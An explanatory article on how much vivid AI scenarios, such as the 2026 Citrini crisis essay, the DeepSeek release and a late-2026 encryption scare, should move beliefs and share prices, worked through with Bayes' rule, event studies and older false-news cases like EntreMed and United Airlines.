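# How vivid AI scenarios move beliefs and prices, and how much they should

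## What a scenario claims, and how much it should change a belief

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go. It usually has dates, actors and a chain of causes, and sometimes includes a probability. Governments write scenarios to test policies, bank supervisors to check whether banks could absorb heavy losses, and investors and AI researchers to argue about what AI will do to jobs, markets or human safety.

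Such stories seldom contain news and mostly extend publicly available facts into the future. Yet some appear to change what people expect, and even what they will pay for shares. In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published an essay about an AI-driven economic crisis, written as a memo from June 2028, and US share prices fell on the next trading day. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman thought the essay may have contributed to the fall, although it "brought no new facts to the table". We need measurements to tell whether a story like that moved prices, and some vocabulary and a little arithmetic to judge whether it should have.

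### Scenarios, forecasts and stress tests

A forecast is a claim about the future with a stated probability and a way to tell whether it came true. "There is a 5% chance that US unemployment goes above 10% before the end of 2028" is a forecast because in 2029 anyone can look up the figures and score the person who made it. Nobody can score a scenario that way if it has no stated probability. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods of how the future might unfold". It distinguishes them from storylines, which are purely qualitative narratives, and from projections, which are a model's estimates of a single element such as emissions. Many AI essays are storylines with a few precise numbers added, and it is worth checking whether any model produced those numbers.

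Readers can't infer a scenario's probability from the fact that a serious institution published it, as the British government's scenarios show. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", and does not assess their likelihood. For the original set, in 2023, the office took five uncertainties and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Staff discarded the inconsistent ones. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and picked the five they found most diverse and informative, without voting on likelihood. The scenarios also assume no intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against them. The government would presumably react, so even an official who found one of the scenarios entirely convincing would have to expect a different outcome.

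A conditional forecast gives the probability of Y if X happens. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts in a single survey. They wrote three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030, and in the "rapid" one AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. They asked how likely each scenario was to be the best match for reality. Economists on average gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. They were also asked to forecast the economy under each scenario. For the late 2040s, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% under rapid progress, compared with 2.5% without assuming any particular scenario. The 3.5% forecast applies only if progress is rapid, which economists on average gave about a one-in-seven chance.

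A story combines these questions. Someone more worried after reading the Citrini essay may have raised the probability of fast AI progress, or the probability of a slump given fast progress, and may not know which. The second matters more than one might guess, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly due to different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less due to different views of how soon such AI will come.

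Finally, a stress test uses a scenario to check whether something would survive it. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* include a recession in which US unemployment peaks at 10% and equity prices fall by about 58%. In the Citrini memo, Fortune (2026) reported, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls by 38%. The Federal Reserve's scenario, published less than three weeks before the memo, therefore had the larger fall in share prices. Both came with similar disclaimers. The Federal Reserve (2026) said its scenarios "are not forecasts and should not be interpreted as predictions", and Citrini described its memo as "a scenario, not a prediction" in a preface reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

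### Evidential weight

How far should a text change a belief? The usual answer comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In the form that the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Bayes' rule* gives for comparing two hypotheses, the rule is:

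posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence's weight. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) illustrates the rule with a medical case. About one person in 15,000 has Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder. At least one particular eye sign appears in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, which is respectable evidence. But a person with the sign still has only about one chance in 1,500 of having the syndrome, because the prior odds were so low.

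Suppose a reader gives an AI-driven economic crisis a 5% chance, then reads a scenario about one and raises the estimate to 20%. The reader's odds have risen from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. That shift is right only if the scenario is 4.75 times as likely to be written, and to reach this reader, in a world where the crisis is coming as in a world where it isn't.

A story made out of public facts is usually not much more likely to appear if the crisis it describes is coming than if it isn't. People have reasons to write about an AI crisis either way, because the subject draws readers and inventing a disaster takes little effort. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an essay going viral in a given year is 60% if the crisis is coming and 50% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and a reader who gave the crisis a 5% chance should move to about 6%. The hypothetical recession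 in the Federal Reserve's stress test is an even clearer example. The law requires a test every year, and the Fed generally makes the scenario more severe when the economy is expanding, so a 10% unemployment rate in the scenario has a likelihood ratio of very nearly 1.

The top half of the ratio is how well the story fits a world in which it comes true, and it fits well because the author wrote it to. The bottom half is how often people would write equally good stories about things that never happen. A reader absorbed in the story has little occasion to think about the bottom half, and can easily make the mistake of judging the scenario by the top half alone.

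The same likelihood ratio also moves people by different amounts, depending on what they believed before. A ratio of 4.75 takes someone from 1% to just under 5%, and someone else from 50% to 83%. Two readers can therefore update correctly on the same text and still end up far apart.

*Bayes' rule*, on the explanatory website Arbital, recommends taking the logarithm of the likelihood ratio so that pieces of evidence can be added together. But each new piece should count only for what it adds to the earlier ones. Five independent texts with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 7.6, enough to take a reader from 5% to about 29%. If four of the five retell the first, the reader should stop at about 7%. A viral essay mostly reaches people through retellings, in posts and articles about it.

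### Long stories and families of stories

Detail has a price. The probability that every step of a story happens is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. With ten steps at 80% each, that comes to 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. At 90% a step it is 35%. A reader can find every single sentence of a story likely and still be looking at a story that probably won't happen. (In experiments, people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a plainer claim contained in it, which is impossible.)

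Sceptics can also misapply this rule. The 80% must be the probability of each step *given the steps before it*. Steps in a good scenario tend to share causes, so once the first happens, the rest become much more likely. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance and each later one has a 97% chance given its predecessors, the whole story has a 61% chance. Each step could still have an 80% chance when considered alone, and a critic who multiplied those ten figures would get 11%, which is too low by a factor of almost six.

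A scenario is usually meant as an example of a family of similar paths, and the family is more probable than any one member. Hardly anyone who writes that a particular firm will cut a particular share of its staff in a particular month intends the month as a forecast. Suppose the published path to 10% unemployment has a 1% chance, and eight variants of it (such as credit trouble before the layoffs, or another industry going first) have a 0.5% chance each. The family then has a 5% chance. Adding a detail to the published version lowers that version's probability but not the family's.

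So a critic can't refute a scenario just by showing that its exact sequence of events is improbable. But an author who claims only "something like this" should say which outcomes would count. Karger and colleagues did so by presenting their three scenarios as "broad benchmarks" and asking which one a panel of experts would judge the best overall match in 2030. Every possible future then belongs to exactly one scenario, and the three probabilities must sum to 100%. The British scenarios don't allow this because they are designed so that the real future may mix several of them.

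### Signs that a belief moved too far

Nobody can observe the right likelihood ratio for an essay, so researchers have to judge whether people overreacted from indirect signs, each of which can be misleading.

In markets, the symptom is a price that moves on old information and then moves back. Economists measure the first move with an event study. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the method. The researcher picks a dated event and a short window around it, then uses an earlier period, such as the preceding 120 days, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return in the window minus the normal return. If a share that usually moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the market falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is about −4.8%.

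An abnormal return alone doesn't show whether investors overreacted. MacKinlay's method assumes that markets are rational and price an event immediately, so it treats the reaction as a measure of what the event was worth. Showing overreaction also requires evidence that the information was already public and that a later price move reversed the first.

Even that case is not conclusive. New good news can lift a price that had fallen for sound reasons, which looks like a reversal. A wrong price can also stay wrong for longer than the study runs. Other events may fall in the same window, as uncertainty over tariffs did on the Monday after the Citrini essay, according to Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026). The method is also hard to apply to a scenario about the whole economy, because subtracting the market's movement subtracts part of the scenario's effect.

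Beliefs that have no market price can still be logically inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the laws of probability as "coherence constraints" on degrees of belief, and Dutch book arguments, which involve sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, as a way to defend them. Suppose that after reading a scenario, someone gives a 20% probability to "AI causes mass layoffs, and the layoffs cause a mortgage crisis" but only 15% to "there is a mortgage crisis, from whatever cause". If the reader will trade at those prices, a bookmaker can sell them a bet that pays one dollar if the first claim is true for 20 cents, and buy from them a bet that pays one dollar if the second is true for 15 cents. The reader then loses at least 5 cents whatever happens.

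Incoherence shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one. The story may have inflated the 20%, or the 15% may have been too low all along and the story exposed the mistake. A reader who raised both figures to 60% would pass the test and might still be far off. Careful respondents may also show little incoherence to begin with. When Karger and colleagues checked their participants' answers for consistency and invited corrections, the overall results hardly changed.

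The remaining symptom comes from experiments in which a researcher randomly assigns people to read either a vivid story or the same claims as a dry list. If the groups end up with different beliefs, the presentation affected them, and at most one group has responded correctly. The story's readers may be closer to the belief that the content justified, because people skim lists. It is also hard to keep the content equal, because the details that make a story vivid are often information too. And if both groups move too far by the same amount, the comparison won't reveal the error.

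### What a text without new facts can add

So far we have treated a text as evidence that is more likely to appear in one world than in another, but texts also contain arguments. Bayes' rule in its simple form assumes someone who has already drawn every conclusion from what they know and listed every way things could go, which no one has. A chess player who overlooks a forced mate learns no new fact about the board when a friend points it out, but is right to change their mind about who is winning. A scenario can likewise legitimately shift a belief by supplying an argument or a possibility that the reader had not considered. Formal models of this kind of learning exist, and they complicate the simple rule considerably. The Citrini essay offered a chain of causes running from AI through lost jobs to lost spending, while the Federal Reserve's harsher recession starts from an abrupt loss of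 appetite for risk, which bank analysts had seen before.

A reader can estimate roughly how much a new possibility should change a belief. The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using the structure of someone else's model with one's own probabilities. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a related, more formal method on the AI risk debate. They asked experts to arrange forecasting questions in simple networks, where the answer to one question affects the forecast for the next.

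If the earlier reader's 5% covered only causes of 10% unemployment they already had in mind, the essay adds a path they hadn't counted. Suppose they give a 30% chance to AI displacing office workers very fast by 2028. Given that, they put the chance of a collapse in spending at 20%, perhaps because they accept Krugman's reply that productivity gains would lower prices and leave other people with more to spend. Given both, they put the chance of unemployment above 10% at one half. Multiplying the three gives the new path a probability of 3%, so the reader should move from 5% to 8%. Moving to 20% would require a new path with a probability of 15%. With the other two figures unchanged, that means treating the collapse in spending as certain once the displacement has happened.

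## AI stories and market prices in 2025 and 2026

### The Citrini essay

Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Substack on Sunday, 22 February 2026. James van Geelen, the firm's chief executive, wrote it with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor (eFinancialCareers, *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*). Neither works for a large financial firm, but their readers had money to invest. Citrini had become the top finance newsletter on Substack after spotting early winners in AI and weight-loss drugs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

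Citrini (2026) writes in a preface that the purpose is "modeling a scenario that's been relatively underexplored" and hopes readers will be better prepared for unlikely but severe losses. The preface gives no probability for the scenario. The narrators then look back from 30 June 2028 and tell the story partly through invented Bloomberg headlines, with company names, dates and percentages.

The trouble starts in software. By late 2025, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) are good enough for companies to build much of the software they used to rent. Others only threaten to, and one renews its contract at a 30% discount. Software firms respond by cutting staff and spending the savings on AI. But firms like ServiceNow charge by the number of users, so customers that cut 15% of their workforce also cancel 15% of their licences.

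In early 2027 ordinary consumers get agents too. An agent will happily compare twenty prices for a box of protein bars, so businesses that live off habit and impatience lose their margins. DoorDash, the US food delivery company, is the "poster child". New rivals pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to the driver, and agents check all of them for every order. Agents then avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens usually tied to the dollar. In the story, Mastercard's shares fall 9% in a day, American Express suffers most, and Synchrony, Capital One and Discover each lose more than 10% over the following weeks. (Discover had no shares left to fall, because Capital One had bought the company in May 2025.)

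The damage spreads because white-collar workers, by the essay's figures, hold half of all jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending. In the scenario, a product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 as an Uber driver, and thousands like her push down the wages of existing drivers. They all spend less. Companies that sell to consumers weaken, cut more staff and buy more AI, in a loop that Citrini says has "no natural brake". Ordinary recessions end when businesses have worked off the excess that caused them, but this downturn continues because the technology causing it keeps getting better and cheaper.

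Debt turns the slump into a financial crisis. Software companies owned by private equity funds begin to default in mid-2027, and the market crashes that November. By June 2028 lenders have begun to doubt the country's $13 trillion of home mortgages, including loans to people with excellent credit. Unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The mortgage crisis still hasn't fully arrived. If it does, the narrators expect shares to fall about 57% in total from that peak.

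### Monday, 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1% on the next trading day, to 6,837.75, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq composite fell 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%. DoorDash and American Express, both mentioned in the essay, each fell more than 6.5%, and a fund of software shares lost 4.8%, according to Nazareth's Bloomberg market report, *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*. US shares rebounded on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that Monday's fall was perhaps the first market fall "partly caused" by self-published fiction.

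Investors also had other reasons to sell. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and over the weekend Trump raised the rate of a replacement tariff from 10% to 15%. The closing edition of Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) reported that the morning's headlines were about tariffs, and the Associated Press named tariffs ahead of AI in explaining the day's trading. Tariffs could well account for part of the fall in the index. They probably explain little of the falls at DoorDash and American Express, which import very little, although both would suffer if consumers cut back.

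IBM had its own bad news. Its shares fell 13%, their worst day since October 2000, after Anthropic announced that its Claude Code agent could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. The announcement was new information about a real product. IBM's drop also distorted the Dow's fall of more than 800 points, which Krugman cited when discussing the essay. The S&P 500's 1% fall is the better figure to explain, because IBM counts for far less in that index than in the Dow, which covers only 30 companies and weights them by share price.

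Investors were already selling on the same theme when the essay appeared. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that shares in companies that sell software by subscription had lost about $2 trillion after new Claude features made investors doubt the companies' future. On 12 February, ten days before the essay, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies they thought AI might displace (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). Citrini's essay could not have caused that fall, which was larger than Monday's. Shares in the private equity firms KKR and Blackstone were down 8.2% and 7.1% by early afternoon on the 23rd. This looks like a response to the essay's passages on private loans, but a midday *Stock Market Update* (2026) described it as renewed pressure after a fall the week before.

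Tuesday's rebound doesn't settle the matter either. Investors may have panicked over a story and then calmed down, or the rebound may have been just another of the roughly 1% moves, up or down, that were common in that month's nervous trading.

### Separating the essay from the rest of the day

A researcher could estimate the essay's effect on share prices by comparing the companies it named with very similar companies it left out. For example, it named DoorDash but not the grocery delivery company Instacart. Tariffs and general worry about AI should have hurt both. The estimate would be how much larger the abnormal falls were for the named companies than for the unnamed ones.

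Citrini presumably named the companies it thought most exposed to AI agents. These might fall furthest on any day of AI worry, even without an essay, so comparing them with their twins could overstate the essay's effect. If the named companies also fell more than their twins on 12 February, before anyone had read the essay, the researcher should subtract that earlier gap. The comparison could also miss some of the essay's effect, because readers who sold DoorDash may have sold Instacart too, for the same reason.

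In the story, Visa's shares fall along with Mastercard's but recover some of the loss because analysts decide that Visa is better prepared for stablecoins. If Visa's real shares also held up better than Mastercard's on 23 February, the difference would be hard to explain by tariffs. Minute-by-minute prices would help researchers study IBM's fall, because they could compare its timing with that of Anthropic's announcement. They would be less help in separating the essay's effect from that of the tariff news, since both came out at the weekend. By 13:10 the S&P 500 had already made more than nine tenths of its eventual fall.

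*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory event study with a comparison group, comes closest to such a study. One of its events is AI-agent news on 24 February, with a window from one trading day before to one day after, which includes the Monday of the Citrini fall. Companies that sell AI agents had abnormal returns close to zero on average, while financial companies that would have to use them did worse. The paper attributes this to investors shifting their attention from what the tools can do to which firms must reorganise around them. The essay's argument could fairly be described the same way. But the study sorts companies by their role, not by whether Citrini named them, and its window covers both the fall and the rebound, so its results don't show how much of either was due to the essay.

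### What a 1% fall implies

Even without knowing how much of the fall to blame on the essay, we can work out what it would mean if the answer were all of it. Treat the price of the index as an average of its value with the crisis and its value without, weighted by probability. If the crisis would destroy 38% of the value, each extra percentage point of probability takes 0.38% off the price. So:

rise in probability = fall in price ÷ loss if the scenario happens

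Dividing a 1% fall by a 38% loss gives a rise of about 2.6 percentage points in the probability of the crisis. Investors who had put that probability at 5% on Friday would have put it at 7.6% on Monday.

The implied rise depends heavily on both the size of the loss and the share of the blame. The table shows the rise in percentage points for different values of each.

| Share of the 1% fall due to the essay | Loss of 28% | Loss of 38% | Loss of 57% |
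|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Half | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| A quarter | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The 28% column is included because the essay measures its 38% fall from a future peak. In the story, the S&P 500 first climbs to nearly 8,000 and then falls 38% to about 4,960, which is only 28% below where the real index closed on the Friday before. But someone who holds shares until 2028 also expects a return. If the index would otherwise have grown by 7% a year, it would have reached about 8,100 by the end of June 2028. A level of 4,960 is 39% below that, so the essay's 38% is about right, though by luck.

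A more serious assumption is that investors value a dollar equally in good times and bad, when a dollar is worth more to someone who has just lost their job or whose other investments have collapsed. If investors value a dollar in the crisis at one and a half times a dollar otherwise, and initially gave the crisis a 5% probability, the same price fall implies that this probability rose by a little under 2 points. The essay could also have made people more nervous about AI in general, and less willing to hold shares, without changing how likely anyone thought this crisis was. Or investors may have come to think a milder outcome more likely. If they were thinking of an AI slump that would cost shareholders only 10%, a 1% fall in prices would mean that its probability had risen by 10 points.

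Whether a rise of 2.6 percentage points is too much depends on where investors started. Someone who moves from 5% to 7.6% is treating the essay as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. From 1%, the same rise requires a ratio of 3.7, which is a lot for a story made of public facts. A reader who learned of a completely new path to a crisis might still reasonably add 2 or 3 points, but professional investors who had spent a month selling software shares had presumably already thought of much of what the essay described. I think 2.6 points is somewhat high for them, but 1.3 points would be unremarkable. Given the tariffs and the general mood, attributing even half of the rise to the essay is generous.

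The falls in single companies are harder to justify. American Express fell by at least 5.5 percentage points more than the market, which fell 1%. If the company would lose 60% of its value in the crisis, the crisis would have to become about 9 percentage points more likely to explain that extra fall. The market's fall requires an increase of only 2.6 points, and the probability of the same crisis can't have risen by both amounts. Part of the gap comes from other pressure on financial shares, which as a group were down 3.4% by early afternoon. The rest could be overreaction, or investors may have believed the part of the story in which agents avoid card fees but not the general collapse.

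Soon after the essay appeared, people could bet on its scenario as a whole. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes prediction markets in which the scenario counts as having happened if at least three of five economic conditions are met before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. These markets provide a probability for the scenario and a way to check it, but they can't show what effect the essay had on beliefs, because no such market existed before it.

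### The critics and the better half of the argument

Most economists who replied accepted that AI might ruin some businesses but denied that this would sink the economy. Krugman pointed out that streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years and no crisis followed. He couldn't think of any case of technology causing a financial crisis by disrupting industries, and noted that the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. The economist Tyler Cowen asked where all the AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could afford to buy anything. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times made a similar argument from the national accounts, which is that if output is growing, consumption, investment or some other kind of spending must be growing too.

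Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published the most detailed rebuttal, by Frank Flight. He noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". These figures count against the claim that the collapse had already begun, but they are weaker evidence about 2027, when most of the damage in the story occurs. Flight's more fundamental argument, as Lichtenberg reported it, is about computing costs. Replacing office workers on that scale would take vastly more computing power than companies use now, and the extra demand would drive up its price. Companies would stop replacing people once the computing for a task cost more than a person. That would be the natural brake that Citrini says is missing, although it would weaken if computing supply grew fast enough.

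Flight also argued that the story works only if workers' income collapses and the owners of AI spend almost none of their gains. Citrini would answer that machines buy nothing and that the people who lose their income are those who spend most of what they earn. This could hold for a while, but companies that invest their profits in data centres are paying builders and electricians.

The disagreement is mainly about debt. Krugman accepted that AI could cause a recession if the people and firms that lose from it had borrowed heavily, because they would then have to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He saw no evidence for this. Citrini proposes mortgages and private loans as the missing debt. This is the part of the story that a bank supervisor could usefully test, but it also has the least evidence behind it, since the scenario requires millions of reliable borrowers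 to lose much of their income within two years.

Some readers thought the essay had expressed a sound worry. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*, an article in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, noted that Indian IT companies had lost roughly $50 billion in market value in February and that software firms were under real pressure on prices. It argued that the essay gave an existing anxiety "a crisp causal structure". Others were more critical of investors than worried about AI. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, complained that people judge the economy by "the sensationalized media output of their smartphone", and Armstrong thought investors in an expensive market were looking for an excuse to sell. Krugman compared the episode to the *War of the Worlds* radio broadcast and blamed tariffs and the threat of war with Iran for making investors so easily alarmed.

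The economist Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for a period of early British industrialisation when output per person grew while wages stagnated. This period supports Citrini's claim that workers can miss out on the gains from a technology for a long time, but it isn't a precedent for a crash, because the British economy kept growing.

The critics attacked the memo's step from damage at individual businesses to a national slump, but mostly did not dispute the damage itself. An investor who agreed with them on every point could still have sold DoorDash that Monday and kept the rest of the index. A few companies' shares fell sharply while the index fell only slightly, which looks more like investors reasoning this way than like a market that believed the whole memo.

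### DeepSeek, January 2025

Thirteen months earlier, a much larger fall had followed important facts that were already public. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in late December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, a tiny fraction of what American companies were thought to be spending, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that anyone could download and that could reason through hard problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model.

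Shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, closed higher on Friday 24 January than they had before R1's release. They fell 17% on Monday 27 January, a week after the release and a month after the famous cost figure. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value that day, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

One explanation is that investors ignored the facts until someone turned them into a story. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart, and Jeffrey Emanuel's long essay *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock* spread widely among technology investors. Headlines compared the $5.6 million with the tens of billions that American companies planned to spend, often without the caveat. An attentive specialist would have learned nothing from any of this about how much computing a good model needs.

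But inattention explains only part of the delay, because new evidence also arrived during it. Outsiders took several days to test R1 and conclude that it was as good as DeepSeek claimed, and the app's popularity was new too. V3's cost figure also meant more in late January than in December, because R1 showed that a top model could be built on a cheap one.

The size of the move still looks odd under the arithmetic from the Citrini case. If cheap AI would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% fall implies that investors raised the probability of cheap AI by 34 percentage points in a day. Someone who started at 10% would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 to reach 44%. There was also a good argument that the news was not bad for Nvidia, since people may buy more chips when each chip does more useful work.

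Nvidia rose almost 9% the next day, recovering less than half of the loss. The shares didn't close above their pre-crash level until June, and by then an unrelated tariff shock had hit the whole market. People can cite the eventual recovery as evidence that investors overreacted, or its slowness as evidence that they were right.

### The encryption scare of late 2026

The Citrini essay contained no new facts, and the facts about DeepSeek were public. In the encryption scare, outsiders could not see important facts, so it is much harder to say what a sensible investor should have done.

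In the last days of November 2026, rumours spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, an encryption method that protects much of online banking and commerce. Early on Sunday the 29th, an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the website of an unfamiliar "Cryptography Incident Review Group", which promised a statement. Anthropic said nothing. Governments issued statements, and people online told each other to fill water jugs and print their documents. The research paper came out on Monday evening. RSA was safe, and the paper described a possible weakness in a different, newer method. Exploiting that weakness would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

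The second stage began on Wednesday 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a warning about encryption. That night, after a briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the findings were a "big deal". He also suggested, in a post he later deleted, that they were worse than breaking a common form of RSA encryption. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem sparks $200B crypto rout, panic cycle* (Sabin, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in 24 hours that week. On Saturday OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in some cryptographic standards, and said that these "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

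The rumour deserved little weight, because people spread alarming stories about encryption whether or not anyone has broken it, and bitcoin doesn't use RSA to protect its coins. Anthropic's silence was slightly stronger evidence, because a company can end a false rumour with one post. But researchers who have agreed to keep a paper secret until a set date will stay silent whether or not the rumour is true.

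An official warning from the NSA would be different, because the agency employs some of the world's best cryptographers and would probably know more than the public about the findings. Suppose it would issue such a warning with a probability of 60% if bitcoin's security were in serious danger and 10% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so an investor who had put the danger at 2% should raise that to about 11%. Because a broken bitcoin would be worth almost nothing, a fall of about 9% in its price would be reasonable. The warning would be much stronger evidence than the Citrini scenario, even though the danger it described would be less concrete.

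The scare also can't explain all of bitcoin's fall that autumn. Sabin wrote that bitcoin had fallen more than 40% since 4 September, but the rumours began almost three months after that date. Some shares also rose, which suggests the panic wasn't general. On the day after the NSA's warning, the security company F5 rose 18%, and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 14%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: The 'AI Fear Arbitrage'*. In February, cybersecurity shares had been among the day's biggest losers because investors feared competition from AI, but in December they rose because investors expected customers to need protection from it.

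In *The Fake A.I. Freakout We Fall for Every Time*, a guest essay in The New York Times that Parekh summarises, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that the public is being manipulated. Tufekci describes a cycle in which rumours about AI cause panic, leading labs call for rules to slow the most advanced work, and the panic turns out to have been overblown. On the Monday of the RSA rumour, before the paper was out, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for more regulation and the company's shares jumped. Tufekci thinks that AI needs regulation, but that the labs' proposals would mostly hold back their competitors, and that the labs could slow down on their own if they were truly frightened. Tufekci claims to be able to prove only that the labs profit from these panics, not that they stage them.

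The charge fits the first stage well. Anthropic could easily have stopped the RSA rumour, and its silence helped its share price. The charge fits the second stage less well, because the labs had found real weaknesses, and publishing the details to calm investors might have helped attackers. Anthropic had also slowed its own work for six weeks, although it was asking for a law that would slow everyone's for 60 to 90 days. A company that profits from a warning may still be right, so the warning deserves some weight, but less than it otherwise would, because the company would have a reason to give it even if the danger were small.

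Tufekci's remedies include independent audits and real access for outside researchers, which would let people without a stake in the share price check such claims. Sabin worries about the effect of overstated warnings in the meantime. In October, people feared that flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, would bring down the internet, but the flaws proved much harder to exploit than the early warnings suggested. Each alarm that fades like this gives people a good reason to discount the next one, even if it is true.

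## Old and false news in share prices

The Citrini essay's effect on prices can't be isolated because too much else was happening at the time. An article's effect is much easier to isolate in two older episodes. In each, a single article moved one company's shares, although the information in it was months or years old.

### EntreMed, 1998

On Sunday 3 May 1998 the New York Times ran a front-page article about two experimental drugs that had made large tumours in mice disappear. EntreMed, a small biotechnology company that had never made a profit, was developing them. Its shares had closed at $12.06 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed at $51.81, more than four times Friday's price.

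Nature had already published the central results of the research in November 1997, and newspapers including the New York Times had covered them. The shares rose 28% on that first publication, to $15.25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. By the Friday before the front-page article, they had lost almost all of that gain. EntreMed's finance chief, Nelson Campbell, told the Los Angeles Times that the shares had soared after the article because more people now knew of the research, not because of any new findings.

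To see how much weight investors gave the article, suppose that EntreMed would be worth $400 a share if the drugs worked in people and nothing if they didn't. A price of $12 then implies a 3% chance of success, and a price of $52 implies 13%. That change requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of almost 5, which is high for a retelling of old news. The article did quote James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, as predicting a cure for cancer within two years (Watson disputed the quotation). Praise from a famous scientist is some evidence, but EntreMed was still at least a year away from seeking permission for human trials.

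Other biotechnology shares rose as well. Good results at one company can be good news for others working on similar ideas, but these results should have raised the other companies' share prices just as much in November.

EntreMed's shares closed above $30 over the next three weeks, keeping at least $18 of the $40 they had gained on the Monday. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) recounts that the economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, who studied the episode, blamed "enthusiastic public attention". The fall from $52 looks like the usual sign of overreaction. The remaining gain could mean that investors stayed too excited for weeks, or that the earlier price of $12 had been too low.

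### United Airlines, 2008

In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. The company survived, and in early September 2008 its shares cost about $12. On Sunday 7 September the old article appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of a Florida newspaper, the Sun-Sentinel, and Google News indexed it. On Monday an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and, at about 10:53, sent a summary to the Bloomberg service that traders use.

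Four minutes later the shares began to plunge. By 11:00 they had fallen to $3, 76% below Friday's close. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading at about 11:07, Bloomberg reported United's denial at 11:16, and a correction followed at 11:29. When trading resumed at 12:30, anyone could read that the story was six years old, but the shares still ended the day at $10.92, 11.2% below Friday's close.

People who bought EntreMed had read a broadly accurate account of research they had probably not heard of, while people who sold United thought it had just gone bankrupt. The United article didn't explicitly give its 2002 date, and it had appeared in a list of current stories. A new bankruptcy was also plausible because United had recently reported a quarterly loss. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the text mentioned a 97-cent share price for United, which was a clue that the story was old. But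 the plunge took about three minutes, and many sellers had probably seen only the summary.

Given what they believed, the sellers reacted reasonably. If bankruptcy would make the shares worthless, a fall from $11.85 to $3 implies that investors put its probability at about 75%. Someone who started at 2% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 150 to reach 75%. A newspaper report of a bankruptcy filing can easily be that strong, because newspapers hardly ever report one that hasn't happened.

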